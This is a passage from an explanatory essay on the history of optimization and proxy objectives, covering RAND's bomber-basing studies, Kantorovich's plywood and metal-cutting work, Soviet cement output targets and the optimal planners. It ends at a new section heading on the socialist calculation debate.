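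The ratio would be a good guide if the Air Force could buy as many copies of the first system as it liked, because fifty copies would destroy 500 targets for $50 billion. But that system consists of old weapons already in stock, and the Air Force may not be able to get more at that price. The ratio doesn't specify the scale of the purchase, so it is the same whether or not more copies are available.

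Subtraction takes scale into account, but it needs a price for each target. If v is the value of destroying one target in billions of dollars, the net gains are:

```
first system:    10v − 1
second system:   200v − 50
```

The second system is better if v is more than 49/190, or about $258 million per target. Hitch and McKean conceded in 1960 that military planners had no generally accepted way to do this subtraction. Analysts therefore usually fixed either the budget or the number of targets and optimized the other, so someone still had to choose the scale.

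Paxson's study only partly fits Watts's description of it as a prime example of the ratio error. Its first ratio divides damage by a fixed sum of money, so it ranks the options in the same order as damage alone would. Paxson's mistake there was fixing the wrong sum. The other two ratios are more open to McKean's objection, since a force that risks few aircraft and destroys few targets can score well on both.

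### Where to base the bombers

In 1951 the Air Force wanted advice on where to build overseas bases for Strategic Air Command, which operated its nuclear bombers. Congress had authorized $1.5 billion for such bases in a single year. Albert Wohlstetter, then a RAND consultant, nearly turned the job down because it looked mechanical and tedious. The general who had requested the study thought planners should first choose bases on purely military grounds and consider cost later.

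The main bomber of the mid-1950s would be the B-47, which could fly to a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. By the routes the analysts considered, Soviet industry was between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from American bases. The Air Force planned to keep most of its B-47s at home in peacetime and move them overseas when war began. Bases near the Soviet Union would shorten the flights, but Soviet bombers could reach them easily. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared four ways of operating:

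- from advanced overseas bases close to the Soviet Union
- from intermediate overseas bases farther back
- from the United States, with tanker aircraft refuelling the bombers in flight
- from the United States, with short refuelling stops at overseas bases

Every system used the same bomber and had to destroy the same set of industrial targets while Soviet aircraft attacked its bases. The analysts calculated what each system would cost over three years, including tankers, supplies, base defences and extra bombers to replace those lost in the air or on the ground. They gave each system the routes and tactics that suited it best. The table shows the cost in billions of dollars at three levels of Soviet attack. The analysts tested the intermediate bases only at the lower two levels.

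| Way of operating the B-47 | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bases, refuelling on the ground overseas | 18.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 |
| US bases, refuelling in the air | 36.0 | 41.8 | 59.6 |
| Advanced overseas bases | 28.4 | 42.5 | 59.8 |
| Intermediate bases around the Soviet Union | 32.0 | 50.2 | – |
| Intermediate bases in Labrador and Newfoundland | 50.5 | 73.6 | – |

Air refuelling was expensive because long flights needed many tankers. Using it to extend the B-47's radius to 3,600 nautical miles tripled the cost of the system, and extending the radius to 5,200 multiplied the cost by ten. Adding an overseas refuelling base raised the cost of buying and running a group of B-47s by only about 15 percent.

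The main problem with advanced bases was losses on the ground. Against a moderate Soviet attack, that system needed 2,793 B-47s, of which 1,500 replaced bombers destroyed while parked. The system with refuelling stops needed 1,625, of which 395 replaced bombers lost on the ground. At the average cost per bomber, this difference accounts for a little over half of the $20 billion gap between the two systems. Bombers that landed only to refuel spent as little as two or three hours at a base near enemy territory, so the base would probably be empty when the Soviets attacked.

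Moving the bases back to an intermediate distance solved neither problem. The flights became longer and needed more tankers, and the bases were still outside the American radar network, so crews would not have had enough warning to fly the bombers to safety.

Wohlstetter (1958) later warned, in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, that a count of surviving bombers was no better as a sole objective. He imagined taking the bombers apart and burying each one under concrete in Antarctica. The bombers would be quite safe, he wrote, but "so also would the enemy". He accepted such a count as an intermediate step for weeding out bad options, as long as the final test also covered whether the bombers could do their job.

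The comparison rested on guesses about Soviet strength, but the recommendation did not depend on any one of them. Refuelling on the ground was the cheapest option at every level of Soviet strength assumed. Its cost rose by about two-thirds from the low level to the high one, while the cost of advanced bases more than doubled. When the analysts instead fixed the budget and counted the targets destroyed, the preferred system had a wider advantage. It left more money for bombers, and once there were enough of them to saturate the Soviet defences, each extra dollar destroyed more targets. Paxson's turboprop was the best choice only while money was short.

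Wohlstetter and his colleagues still used damage to industry as their proxy, although in 1958 Wohlstetter agreed with those who called deterring war the Air Force's most important objective. He admitted that analysts seldom put deterrence into their models, and gave a made-up example of the consequences. If the United States strikes first, a force based overseas destroys three-quarters of the Soviet bombers, while a force based at home destroys a quarter. If the Soviet Union strikes first, the overseas force loses three-quarters of its own aircraft and can barely retaliate. The overseas force therefore invites an attack, even though it does more damage in a first strike. The 1954 study largely avoided this problem by assuming that the Soviet Union would strike first.

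Andrew Marshall, a RAND colleague who had read an earlier draft, told Watts in 2016 that the bombers' survival became the main criterion only as the study went on. Marshall was recalling events from about sixty years earlier, but his account fits how the project grew from a question about sites into one about the whole force. The team wanted a system that would work reasonably well in many different wars rather than a single best plan, and they used no linear programming.

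The team gave the Air Force some 92 briefings. After a group of staff officers reviewed the study, the Air Force adopted its main recommendation, to keep the bombers in the United States and refuel them on the ground overseas. Quade later credited the study with saving a billion dollars in planned construction overseas. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to RAND, because by 1954 the Air Force had already adopted refuelling stops for some of its B-47s, perhaps partly because of the briefings. The advice was also easy to accept because it called for roughly as many bombers as the Air Force already planned to have and used overseas sites already in its programme, whereas Paxson's advice would have meant giving up the jets.

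### Analysis as a weapon in budget fights

The Air Force rejected Paxson's bomber but soon adopted his method, systems analysis. Watts, drawing on the historian David Jardini, links this to the services' competition for money. In April 1949 the defense secretary cancelled the Navy's new supercarrier days after work on its keel began, which in effect left long-range atomic attack to the Air Force. In the struggle that followed, many airmen saw that the "apparent scientific rigor" of systems analysis could help them win funds.

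This is good evidence that airmen wanted the method for more than its answers, since they had just rejected its most ambitious one. It doesn't show that analysis only served their interests. The air base study recommended building less overseas than the Air Force had planned, and the Air Force agreed. But the four systems it compared all relied on Air Force bombers, which suited the client. The study therefore couldn't show whether the money would do more good in the Navy, or how large the Air Force's share of the budget should be.

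The choice of criterion also leaves room for bias. James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became defense secretary, wrote in 1967 that measures of merit for higher-level problems would always have a substantial subjective element. Kahn and Mann accepted that an analysis could elaborately rationalize a position chosen in advance. They thought making the reasoning explicit gave some protection, because readers could then reach their own conclusions. This worked in Paxson's case, because Kenney's staff could find and argue about his assumptions of a small budget and a single strike.

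That protection is weaker when the decisive assumption is deep inside a large model. Wohlstetter described a study of bombing systems in which the preferred system's whole advantage came from the cost of defending bases on the ground. The model was fairly elaborate, but its builders had chosen those costs arbitrarily.

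## Cutting metal at the Egorov railway car plant

A plan for cutting sheet metal is easier to check than a model of a bomber force, because a reader can redo the arithmetic on paper. The Egorov railway car plant in Leningrad tried Kantorovich's methods in 1948 and 1949, and by one account the plant saved so much metal that Communist Party officials accused Kantorovich of sabotage. The plant's objective came from the plywood problem that had started him on this work ten years earlier.

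### Plywood in complete sets

The Plywood Trust had eight machines for peeling five kinds of wood into thin sheets. The machines differed in which kinds they peeled best. In a day, one could peel 3 units of the first kind or 13.5 of the fourth, while another could peel 5 or 14.8. The trust wanted the five kinds in fixed proportions, from 10 percent of the first to 36 percent of the fourth. Kantorovich (1960) reported in *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, a translation of his 1939 booklet, that the best division of machine time gave 5 percent more wood than having every machine peel all five kinds in the required mix. The gain was small because the machines were much alike. In an invented example with more varied machine tools, the gain was 11 percent.

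Kantorovich's device of fixing the proportions in advance and maximizing the number of complete sets is the *given assortment*. A set here is 100 units of wood in the required mix. If z1 to z5 are the amounts of each kind, the objective is:

```
maximize   the smallest of   z1/10,  z2/12,  z3/28,  z4/36,  z5/14
```

A surplus of one kind adds nothing to this score. The problem is still a linear program because it maximizes the number of sets, s, while requiring at least 10s pieces of the first kind, 12s of the second and so on.

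Kantorovich chose this objective because a Soviet enterprise had to meet the state plan for each of its products. An enterprise that met its total in rubles or tons but got the mix wrong left the country with too much of some goods and too little of others, and could hold up the plants that depended on it. He admitted that many enterprises were doing this, for reasons that had much to do with how the state judged their managers. Fixing the assortment removes the reward for making more of whatever is easiest. But it relies on the proportions being correct, and economists argued for decades over who could set them for a whole country.

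He also saw that a bad plan could look good on the usual measures. In one example, three excavators have to do three kinds of digging, 20,000 cubic metres of each. The best assignment takes 282 hours and a poor one takes 322, 14 percent longer. Under the poor assignment, every machine is still busy throughout and every crew meets its hourly norm, so the waste "could not be revealed by any of the usual indicators".

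### How two machines produce a price

In *L. V. Kantorovich*, Gardner (1990) reduces the plywood problem to two machines and two woods, here called A and B. The first machine can peel 10 units of either wood a day. The second can peel 20 units of A or 40 of B. The plan calls for equal amounts of A and B.

If each machine makes equal amounts of A and B, together they complete about 18 pairs. If the first peels only A and the second only B, they produce 50 units, the largest possible total, but only 10 pairs. The best plan keeps the first machine on A and has the second spend half its day on each wood. This produces 20 pairs from a total of 40 units.

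To peel one more unit of A, the second machine must peel two fewer units of B, so at the best plan A is worth twice as much as B. Suppose a planner announced values of 2 for a unit of A and 1 for a unit of B, and told each operator to maximize the value of the day's output. The first operator would peel only A, for a value of 20 instead of 10. The second operator's output would be worth 40 with any mixture. The first operator can therefore choose correctly from the values alone, but someone still has to tell the second how much of each wood to peel.

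Kantorovich called such prices "resolving multipliers". Gardner shows that they are among the shadow prices of the corresponding linear program. A unit of A is worth two-thirds of a complete pair, and a unit of B is worth one-third. If the plant received an extra unit of A, the second machine could switch a little of its time to B, and output would rise by two-thirds of a pair.

Kantorovich found the prices by trial. He might start with 5 for A and 3 for B. At those prices, the second machine earns 120 on B but only 100 on A, so both operators specialize and there is too little A. Raising A's price to 6 lets the second machine earn 120 on either, which solves the problem. The full plywood problem took seven rounds of adjustment. Van de Panne and Rahnama, in *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming*, later showed that the procedure is equivalent to the simplex method with a special rule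 for choosing each step.

The shadow prices depend on the assortment as well as the machines. If the plan called for nine units of B for every unit of A, the first machine would peel some of each, and A would be worth only as much as B. A planner therefore can't use the prices to check whether the assortment is right, because the calculation takes the assortment as given.

### Gosplan's refusal

Kantorovich thought that prices which could coordinate machines in a factory could also coordinate a country's factories. He set this out in a manuscript in 1942. The mathematician Sergei Sobolev sent it to Gosplan, the state planning committee, which condemned it at a meeting the next year.

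Some objections were practical. Uchoa and Sadykov (2024), in *Kantorovich and Zalgaller (1951)*, report that critics thought the calculations would need a vast staff of human computers. This was a fair point in 1943, eight years before a computer first ran the simplex method. But the main objections were ideological. Marxist theory held that labour alone gives goods their value, whereas Kantorovich's models treated labour as one scarce resource among several, and his multipliers looked like market prices. Kantorovich recalled a statistician telling the meeting that "the fascist Pareto", meaning the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, also talked about an optimum. There was also a closed-door discussion of whether to arrest Kantorovich.

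Kantorovich tried again in 1944. Vladimir Starovsky, who headed Gosplan's statistical agency, replied that he considered any practical use of the suggestions in Gosplan's work impossible, and Kantorovich gave up national planning for the time being. Boldyrev and Düppe quote the letter in *Programming the USSR* but caution that the accessible archives don't allow a full reconstruction of how Gosplan's officials reacted. None of the recorded objections concerns whether complete sets were the right thing to maximize.

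Gosplan objected less to optimization within single industries. Its economists turned Kantorovich down again in 1954, but accepted his methods for transport and for cutting materials at the local level. A plant could optimize its own cutting, while quotas rather than Kantorovich's prices continued to coordinate it with other plants.

### The trial and the complaint about scrap

The Egorov plant used large quantities of metal for its all-metal railway cars. Viktor Zalgaller, a researcher at the Leningrad branch of the Mathematical Institute, did most of the work there under Kantorovich's supervision. The work is well documented in a 197-page book on cutting that the two men published in 1951, which includes real problems from the plant with 63 and 71 different rectangles. In the preface, which Uchoa and Sadykov translate, Kantorovich thanks the plant's technologists, foremen and workers. The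 two men called the shadow prices "indices" in the book, probably to avoid objections.

What followed is less certain. According to Gardner, the new cutting patterns halved the plant's scrap, leaving the region's steelworks with much less scrap to use. Party headquarters in Leningrad summoned Kantorovich on a charge of sabotaging the economy, and the military, which needed him for its atomic programme, rescued him. Gardner took the story from *L. V. Kantorovich* (1979) by Katsenelinboigen, an émigré Soviet economist who had known Kantorovich. In *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union*, Katsenelinboigen (1986) mentions a conversation with Kantorovich about his early work, so he may have heard the story from him directly, but he published it some thirty years after the event.

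Two popular biographies tell a milder version. NeMoskva (2026) writes that in 1949 a railcar plant improved its use of metal by 4 percent and nearly lost its bonus because it had missed its plan for scrap. Its superiors then demanded another 4 percent for the following year, which would have required using 101 percent of the metal. Kantorovich had to supply a paper from the Academy of Sciences explaining that more than 100 percent was impossible. Scientific Russia's *Leonid Vitalyevich Kantorovich* describes the same two consequences without the figures. Neither biography mentions a summons or a shortage at the steelworks, or gives a source, and both versions may come from a single anecdote.

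The numbers are consistent. If the plant went from using 93 percent of its metal to using 97 percent, its scrap fell by a little more than half, from 7 percent to 3, and another four-point gain would have meant using 101 percent. Kantorovich did work on the atomic calculations, and Boldyrev and Düppe found that he was excused from teaching in the summer of 1948 to concentrate on them. The missed scrap plan is therefore fairly believable, but Katsenelinboigen is the only source for the charge of sabotage.

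The complaint deserves an answer even if no official made it in those words, because steelworks do need scrap and the plant's calculation left them out.

### Ninety boards instead of a hundred

Kantorovich's booklet has a cutting problem small enough to settle the matter. It concerns wooden boards, but the arithmetic is the same for metal bars. A builder needs 100 sets of pieces, each with one piece of 2.9 metres, one of 2.1 and one of 1.5, and has boards 7.4 metres long. The simplest method is to cut one set from each board. That takes 100 boards and leaves 0.9 metres of each, or 90 metres of scrap. The best plan combines three patterns:

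| Pieces cut from one board (metres) | Left over | Boards cut this way |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 | 0 | 30 |
| 2.9 + 2.9 + 1.5 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2.9 + 2.1 + 2.1 | 0.3 | 50 |

This makes the same 100 sets from 90 boards and leaves 16 metres of scrap. The first pattern wastes nothing but yields no 2.1-metre pieces. An optimizer that only minimized scrap could cut every board that way and never complete a set, so the problem needs the given assortment, as it did for plywood.

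The shadow prices, measured in boards, are 0.4 for the longest piece, 0.3 for the middle one and 0.2 for the shortest. Every pattern in the table yields pieces worth exactly one board. Cutting a board by the simplest method yields pieces worth only 0.9 of a board.

With 63 shapes, nobody could list all the possible patterns in advance, so Kantorovich and Zalgaller used the prices to search for patterns. They began with a few, calculated the prices, and looked for a new pattern whose pieces were worth more than the bar or sheet they came from. They swapped it in, recalculated the prices, and repeated the search until no such pattern remained. In one of their worked examples, this reduced the material for each finished article from about 1.61 bars to 1.5.

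All the material that the builder cuts ends up either in a piece or as scrap. The 100 sets contain 650 metres of pieces, so:

```
new material = 650 + scrap

simplest method:   740 = 650 + 90
best plan:         666 = 650 + 16
```

Scrap and the need for new material both fall by 74 metres. Any plan that supplied more scrap to somebody else would need an equal amount of extra new material.

The plant's objective can include the steelworks by giving credit for scrap. Let a metre of new material cost p and a metre of scrap bring in s:

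```
net cost = p × (650 + scrap) − s × scrap
         = 650p + (p − s) × scrap
```

As long as new material costs more per metre (p) than scrap sells for (s), every extra metre of scrap raises the net cost, so the plan with 90 boards remains the best, although the income from scrap changes how much it saves. For example, if new material costs 10 a metre and scrap sells for 4, the simplest method costs 7,040 and the best plan costs 6,596.

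The answer reverses only if scrap is worth more than new material. Kantorovich gave good reasons why it normally isn't. Someone has to weld or remelt it, or it goes to a less valuable use, as when builders burn offcuts for fuel. More generally, if scrap metal were worth more than new sheet, it would make sense to cut up new sheets and send them straight back to the furnace. A steelworks might conceivably need scrap that badly for a week, but no sensible plan would let the shortage last.

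A salt limit changed Dantzig's menu, but putting the value of scrap into the plant's objective leaves the cutting plan as it was.

### Revising the scrap quota

A scrap quota has the opposite effect. If the builder must deliver 90 metres of scrap, as in the previous year, it can either go back to cutting one set per board or keep the better patterns and chop up ten whole boards. Either way, it uses 100 boards for the same 100 sets, and each metre of scrap required beyond 16 uses up a metre of new material.

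So the fault lay with the quota. It was presumably meant to keep the furnaces supplied, and scrap tonnage was a reasonable proxy while the plant cut metal in the old way, since low deliveries could mean that offcuts were rusting in the yard. After the change, low deliveries meant that the plant needed less steel. The quota also conflicted with what officials said they wanted. Kantorovich's booklet cites a 1939 Leningrad newspaper report that another factory had lost 580 tons of metal in three months through bad cutting.

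The steelworks could still have had a problem. If the plant delivered 74 tons less scrap and the steelworks had to produce as much steel as before, they would have needed more iron from elsewhere to meet their target. But the plant was also taking 74 tons less new steel. A planner who saw both changes could have lowered the steelworks' target by 74 tons, so that they no longer needed the missing scrap. If the country wanted the steel for other uses, the planner could have kept the target, found more pig iron for the furnaces and sent the saved steel to another plant. In either case, the planner needed to revise the plant's scrap quota, its steel allocation, and either the steelworks' target or their iron supply. Otherwise, the plant would have missed its scrap plan and the steelworks would have run short of iron, even though the plant had saved steel.

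To keep the plant collecting its offcuts, the state could have asked for a share of whatever scrap it produced instead of a fixed tonnage. It could also have paid less for scrap than the price of new steel, which is close to McKean's advice for the idle trucks. The plant would then have had a reason to deliver its offcuts but not to create more. Such prices connect a unit's test of success with the aims of the level above it, and Katsenelinboigen regards this use of them as the main theoretical contribution of later Soviet work on planning large systems. It requires prices that reflect scarcity, which Gosplan had refused to consider in 1943.

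The demand for a further 4 percent was a separate mistake, because the plant could not keep improving at the same rate. It had already made most of the savings possible from better cutting plans. In the board example, the share of material that ends up in pieces rises from 88 to 98 percent, and no cutting plan can do better with these lengths. Further savings have to come from changing the plan's fixed inputs, such as the size of the boards. When Kantorovich added 50 boards of 6.4 metres to 100 of the usual length, scrap fell from 2.4 percent of the material to 1.3 percent.

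## Soviet output targets and the cement industry

Soviet enterprises had to meet many targets, such as the scrap quota at the Egorov plant. The output target usually mattered most, because managers' bonuses and jobs depended on it. In the cement industry of the 1930s, that target was set in tons. *Soviet Planning and Spatial Efficiency*, a later study of the industry, recalculated where the cement should have gone, how strong it should have been and where the plants should have been built. Its figures help to show which decisions the tonnage target distorted.

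### How targets reached a plant

Gosplan drew up the yearly plan by comparing the country's need for each good with what its factories could make. Its staff did this by hand through the 1960s. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said 2016), a data scientist's summary of two books on the subject, describes the planners' shortcuts. They often tracked only the 10,000 most important goods, and a factory that needed something outside the list could stand idle for months. They also grouped thousands of types of steel tube into a few broad classes and measured each class in tons. When they raised one target, they usually raised the targets of the direct suppliers but not of those suppliers' own suppliers.

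For most of the 1930s, a cement target passed from Gosplan to the ministry for heavy industry, then to its administration for building materials, then to Soiuztsement, which ran most of the cement plants, and finally to the individual plant. Planners at the top could not know in detail what each customer needed, so they set a total in a single unit and left much of the rest to the plant. Western economists called such a measure a *success indicator*, as in Nove's *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958).

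The unit used to set a target favoured some kinds of output over others. Tube mills with targets in tons preferred thick tubes, which were heavy and easy to make, so thin tubes were always scarce. Cotton mills with targets in linear metres stretched their cloth by about 7 percent and wove it very narrow. Makers of electric motors with targets in horsepower concentrated on large motors. Transport organizations with targets in tonne-kilometres did best by carrying heavy goods long distances. Stretching the cloth was gaming, because it added length but no cotton. The tube mills did not need to cheat, because thick tubes were real products that the target overvalued.

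Targets in rubles rewarded factories for using expensive materials, which raised the value of their output, and for raising prices. According to a declassified CIA report, Soviet enterprises could raise prices under the guise of introducing new products, and official statistics counted the increase as real growth. The problem was worst in machinery, where products were complex and varied. The CIA's analysts compared the output of individual products with the plan in physical units and concluded that the overall plans could not have been achieved.

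Targets also had deadlines, often monthly. Materials tended to arrive late, so a factory might work slowly for weeks and then rush at the end of the month with substitute materials and improvised tools. The goods made in those last days were often of poor quality but still counted fully toward the target.

### Why managers hid capacity

A factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. The railcar plant's superiors, for example, reportedly demanded a further 4 percent. To see how this affects a manager, suppose a plant can make 110,000 tons a year and has a target of 100,000. The manager earns a bonus of 30 percent of salary for meeting the target and another 2 percent for each thousand tons above it. Each year's output becomes the next year's target, and targets never come down.

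If the plant goes straight to 110,000 tons, the manager earns 50 percent in the first year and 30 percent in each of the next four, or 170 percent in all. If it raises output by 2,000 tons a year instead, the manager earns 34 percent every year, also 170 percent in all. The slower path gives the country 20,000 fewer tons over the five years, while the manager earns the same total but receives some of it later.

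The cautious plan is also safer. If late deliveries hold the plant to 105,000 tons in the third year, the manager who went straight to 110,000 misses the target and loses the whole 30 percent. The cautious manager still beats a target of 104,000 and loses only 2 percent.

A better unit of measurement would not fix this. Even if the plan counted exactly what customers wanted, managers would have the same reason to hold back, and the next plan would be based on false capacity figures. According to Said, managers routinely lied about their factories' capacity to get more resources.

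### Shipping cement in 1936

Cement is heavy and cheap, so moving it costs a lot relative to its value. In the 1930s freight made up about half of its delivered cost, and the average ton travelled about three times as far as before the revolution. Soviet writers often blamed the sellers for the long hauls, citing crosshauls in which Vol'sk, on the Volga, sent cement to Moscow while Moscow sent its own cement east to Gor'kii.

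*Soviet Planning and Spatial Efficiency* tests this complaint with a linear program for rail shipments in the first half of 1936. It covers ten producing regions and 28 consuming regions. If x<sub>ij</sub> is the number of tons shipped from region i to region j, and c<sub>ij</sub> is the shortest rail distance between them, the problem is:

```
minimize     the sum of all  c_ij × x_ij                     (ton-kilometres)
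subject to   shipments from region i = tons produced there   (10 equations)
             shipments to region j   = tons used there       (28 equations)
             every x_ij ≥ 0
```

The best schedule needed 7.3 percent fewer ton-kilometres than the actual one. After adjusting for cement shipments that the program left out, such as those by water and truck, the study estimated that transport costs could have been about 7 percent lower.

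Some of that 7 percent was not waste. The program treated all cement as the same, but some customers needed a special type that their nearest plant did not make. Allowing for this and for the building seasons might lower the figure to 5 percent. But the program also treated regions as single points, so it could not detect detours inside them. Actual hauls were 2.1 percent longer than the program's distances implied. Even if all of that was waste, the total saving would have been only about 9 percent.

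Market economies did no better. James Henderson found that transport costs in the American coal industry in 1947, 1949 and 1951 were 13 to 25 percent above the optimum. On the same basis, the Soviet figure is about 8 percent. The comparison is rough, because Henderson minimized production and transport costs together. A study of Indian cement in the 1950s found possible savings of 6 to 13 percent in rail transport.

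Two Soviet critics, Smurov and Slivitskii, cited 1935 as proof that better marketing could shorten cement hauls. The average haul fell from 1,684 kilometres in 1934 to 807 in the second half of 1935, although the location of production had barely changed. But the Far East and Eastern Siberia took a much smaller share of the country's cement, which shortened the average by about 550 kilometres. A new plant at Spassk, in the Far East, made only 2.7 percent of national output, but it replaced cement that had travelled some 11,500 kilometres, which cut the average by another 300 kilometres. Together the two changes explain nearly the whole drop. The average haul was a poor proxy for good marketing because it depended mostly on where people were building.

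A single marketing agency, Soiuzstromsbyt, received orders from Gosplan and divided them among plants that made about 90 percent of the country's cement. Its staff could compare every plant with every customer, and there were only 280 routes between the ten producing regions and the 28 consuming regions. The study credits the good result to the staff's planning. The staff had no financial reason to plan well, because buyers paid the freight and could not choose their supplier, but they presumably had no reason to prefer long hauls either.

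Around 1941 the state introduced zonal prices, under which every buyer in a zone paid the same price, delivery included. This moved freight costs from the buyers to the industry and in principle gave sellers a reason to shorten their hauls, but the study found no sign that anyone judged the sellers by profit. The shipping schedules had also needed little correction before the change.

### Weak cement by the ton

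The linear program treated the amount and strength of the cement each plant produced as fixed. Builders need less strong cement than weak cement to make the same concrete. According to coefficients that Soviet specialists published after the war, a ton of grade 200 cement can replace 0.63 tons of grade 400. At the plant, a ton of grade 200 cost about 68 percent as much as a ton of grade 400. The table compares the two grades for the same job, using the study's estimate that rail transport cost 1.2 kopeks per ton-kilometre.

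| For the same concrete | Grade 400 | Grade 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Tons credited to the plan | 1,000 | 1,590 |
| Production cost (grade 400 = 100) | 100 | 108 |
| Freight over 1,000 km, in rubles | 12,000 | 19,000 |

The weaker cement costs more to make and much more to move, but it earns 59 percent more credit. In 1936 a new system raised the number of grades and types to 17. That year Gosplan dropped the breakdown by grade from the annual plan forms, perhaps because 17 items were too many to follow. *Soviet Planning and Spatial Efficiency* reports that the cement administration also set no grade requirements for its plants. It did set targets for blending in additives, which were cheaper than the cement they replaced.

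In March 1936 a decree allowed plants to put additives into Portland cement, the main type, without changing its name. Output rose sharply that year, and much of the gain in tonnage came from the additives. The blended product seems to have been a failure, and the plants cut back on it in 1937. Portland output then fell by about 12 percent, although the kilns were producing almost exactly as much per cubic metre as before.

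Only about a fifth of the industry's cement met the grade 400 standard, even late in the decade. The study calculates that 4.2 million tons of grade 400 could have replaced the 5.4 million tons made in 1937. That would have saved 5 percent of production costs and 22.5 percent of transport costs, about three times what a perfect shipping schedule could have saved. The calculation assumes that prices reflected costs and that builders could always use less of a stronger cement, which may not be true for every job. But the plants had the technology to make stronger cement, mainly by grinding it finer, roasting it longer and leaving out the additives.

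After the war, a Soviet specialist proposed measuring cement output in tons adjusted for strength. This would remove the reward for making weak cement, but 1,590 tons of grade 200 would still earn the same credit as 1,000 tons of grade 400, despite needing 59 percent more freight. Planners who want to save transport also have to count the tons shipped.

Missing a target sometimes avoided waste. In the first half of 1936, the plan called for shipping 20.8 percent of Soiuztsement's cement in bags, but the plants shipped only 14.4 percent that way. Bags cost about 14 rubles a ton and prevented the loss of roughly a tenth of the cement. For weak, cheap cement on short or medium journeys, they cost more than the cement they saved was worth. The plants probably fell short because installing bagging machinery took time and money away from producing tonnage, rather than because they wanted to avoid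 this waste.

### Plants far from their customers

The choice of sites for new plants wasted even more. In 1929 planners expected cement use in Siberia and the Far East to rise 639 percent by 1932/33, but planned to raise production there by only 256 percent. Under the plan, these regions would go from making 99 percent of the cement they used to making 46 percent.

The west attracted new plants because cement was cheaper to make there. In the early 1930s, a ton of middle-grade cement cost 22 rubles in Ukraine and 51 in the Far East. But shipping Ukrainian cement the 9,500 kilometres to the Far East added 14 rubles for bags and 115 for freight. With handling, it cost about 152 rubles on arrival, three times as much as the local product.

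*Soviet Planning and Spatial Efficiency* compares the actual pattern of cement production in 1940 with one in which most regions supply themselves. Under the alternative, production would have cost 7 percent more and transport 70 percent less. The delivered cost, including packing and lost powder, would have been 33 percent lower, or 24 percent lower if hauls within each region were twice as long as the study assumed. The calculation omits the cost of underusing older plants on the Volga and in the Caucasus, so choosing better sites only for new plants would probably have saved less.

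The tonnage target was only part of the cause. It gave the industry a reason to build where production was cheap, but railway charges before 1939 also understated the cost of long hauls, so even a planner who counted freight would have had the wrong figures. The state also failed to carry out some of the eastern projects it had approved. The plan for 1933–37 included a plant in Eastern Siberia that did not produce cement until 1945. Planners published almost nothing about their choice of sites before 1937, so the study's account of their motives is inferred from the results.

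Soiuzstromsbyt dealt with both the sender and the receiver of every shipment, and its schedules were close to optimal. But the officials who chose cement grades and factory sites were accountable mainly for the tons that factories produced, while someone else paid the freight. McKean described this kind of suboptimization.

### The optimal planners and the steel mills

From the late 1950s, a group of economists and mathematicians who became known as the optimal planners tried to bring Kantorovich's methods into national planning. In April 1960, Kantorovich and the economist V. S. Nemchinov organized a conference that drew more than 600 people. In 1963, the Academy of Sciences founded the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow. The institute hoped to design a "system of optimal functioning" for the whole economy. Kantorovich thought it expected too much, according to *In the service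 of plenty*, and in the 1970s he concentrated on particular industries.

In the steel industry, about 60,000 customers ordered 10,000 kinds of product from 500 producers. That allows up to 5 million pairings of producer and product, although most mills could make only some of the products. Like the Plywood Trust's machines, the mills differed in which products they made efficiently. The optimal planners took the orders and each mill's capacity as given, and used linear programming to decide how much of each product each mill should make. Adding delivery costs makes this a larger version of the cement problem, with many products instead of one.

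Gossnab, the state supply committee, commissioned a computerized management system for the industry. Kantorovich (1976), in *Optimal Utilization of Rolling and Pipe Mills*, argued that the supply agencies' experience pointed to ways to realize the advantages of a socialist economy. Said, however, describes the optimal planners' gains in various industries as modest, and *In the service of plenty* calls it unclear whether the steel model worked satisfactorily or raised productivity much.

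A schedule of this kind fixes the mix of products in advance, as Kantorovich's given assortment does, but it leaves the mill's own tonnage target in place. Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of thick tube a day, at 20 kilograms a metre, or 60 tons of thin tube, at 10 kilograms a metre. That is 5,000 metres of thick tube or 6,000 of thin, so a customer who needs length is better off with thin tube. If the schedule gives half the mill's time to each, the mill averages 80 tons a day. To meet a target of 90 tons a day, it can spend at most a quarter of its time on thin tube.

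Thin tubes were already scarce when planners worked by hand, but it is harder to establish how much the same incentive disrupted the computed schedules. Katsenelinboigen, who worked in the movement for fifteen years, wrote that even when people managed to build practical models, the system rejected them "as if they were a foreign body".

The models were also flawed, because administrators had set the prices in the objective functions without regard to scarcity. In the plywood example with two machines, equal prices for the two woods would lead the second operator to peel only B, which would halve the number of complete pairs. For political reasons, some cement plants also stayed open although the calculations showed they were too inefficient or too far from their customers.

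In 1965 the government began a reform that made sales and profitability the main success indicators. In *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, Fedorenko (1967), a leading figure among the optimal planners, expected the reform to make production more efficient. Katsenelinboigen thought it was dangerous in the form its supporters had in mind, because they wanted enterprises to pursue profit at prices based on the labour theory of value. Profit is a broader measure than tonnage, but a factory that pursues profit at the wrong prices will still make the wrong things.

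The optimal planners had also assumed that enterprises would report their capacity fully and accurately. Katsenelinboigen points out that workers will do this only if it serves their own interests. In the 1970s A. Ya. Lerner's group at a Moscow research institute tried to design incentives for enterprises to disclose their true capacity. Lerner lost his job after asking to emigrate to Israel, and the work went little further.

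By then Gosplan was losing what interest it had in mathematical methods. In the early 1970s it made its department for them part of another department. Its journal published ten articles on the subject in 1972 and only two in 1979. Kantorovich later complained to the president of the Academy of Sciences that the number of industries using such calculations had halved between the five-year plan of 1976–80 and the next one.

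## The socialist calculation debate

The optimal planners hoped to run a whole economy on calculated prices. Economists elsewhere had been arguing since 1920 over whether any state could do this. Their dispute, the *socialist calculation debate*, concerned a state that owns all the factories, mines and machines, so there is no market for them. Without that market, how would planners know whether a ton of steel did more good in a bridge or a tractor?

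Sceptics have given three reasons why the planners would fail, and people often merge them. The plan might be too large to compute, the data might be impossible to gather, or nobody might be able to state the objective, since it has to specify how much each good is worth in terms of every other. A faster computer helps only with the first problem. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) made a similar distinction in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He wrote that if planners had all the relevant information and a given system of preferences, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", but he thought no society ever faces a problem that easy.

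### Choosing a railway route without prices

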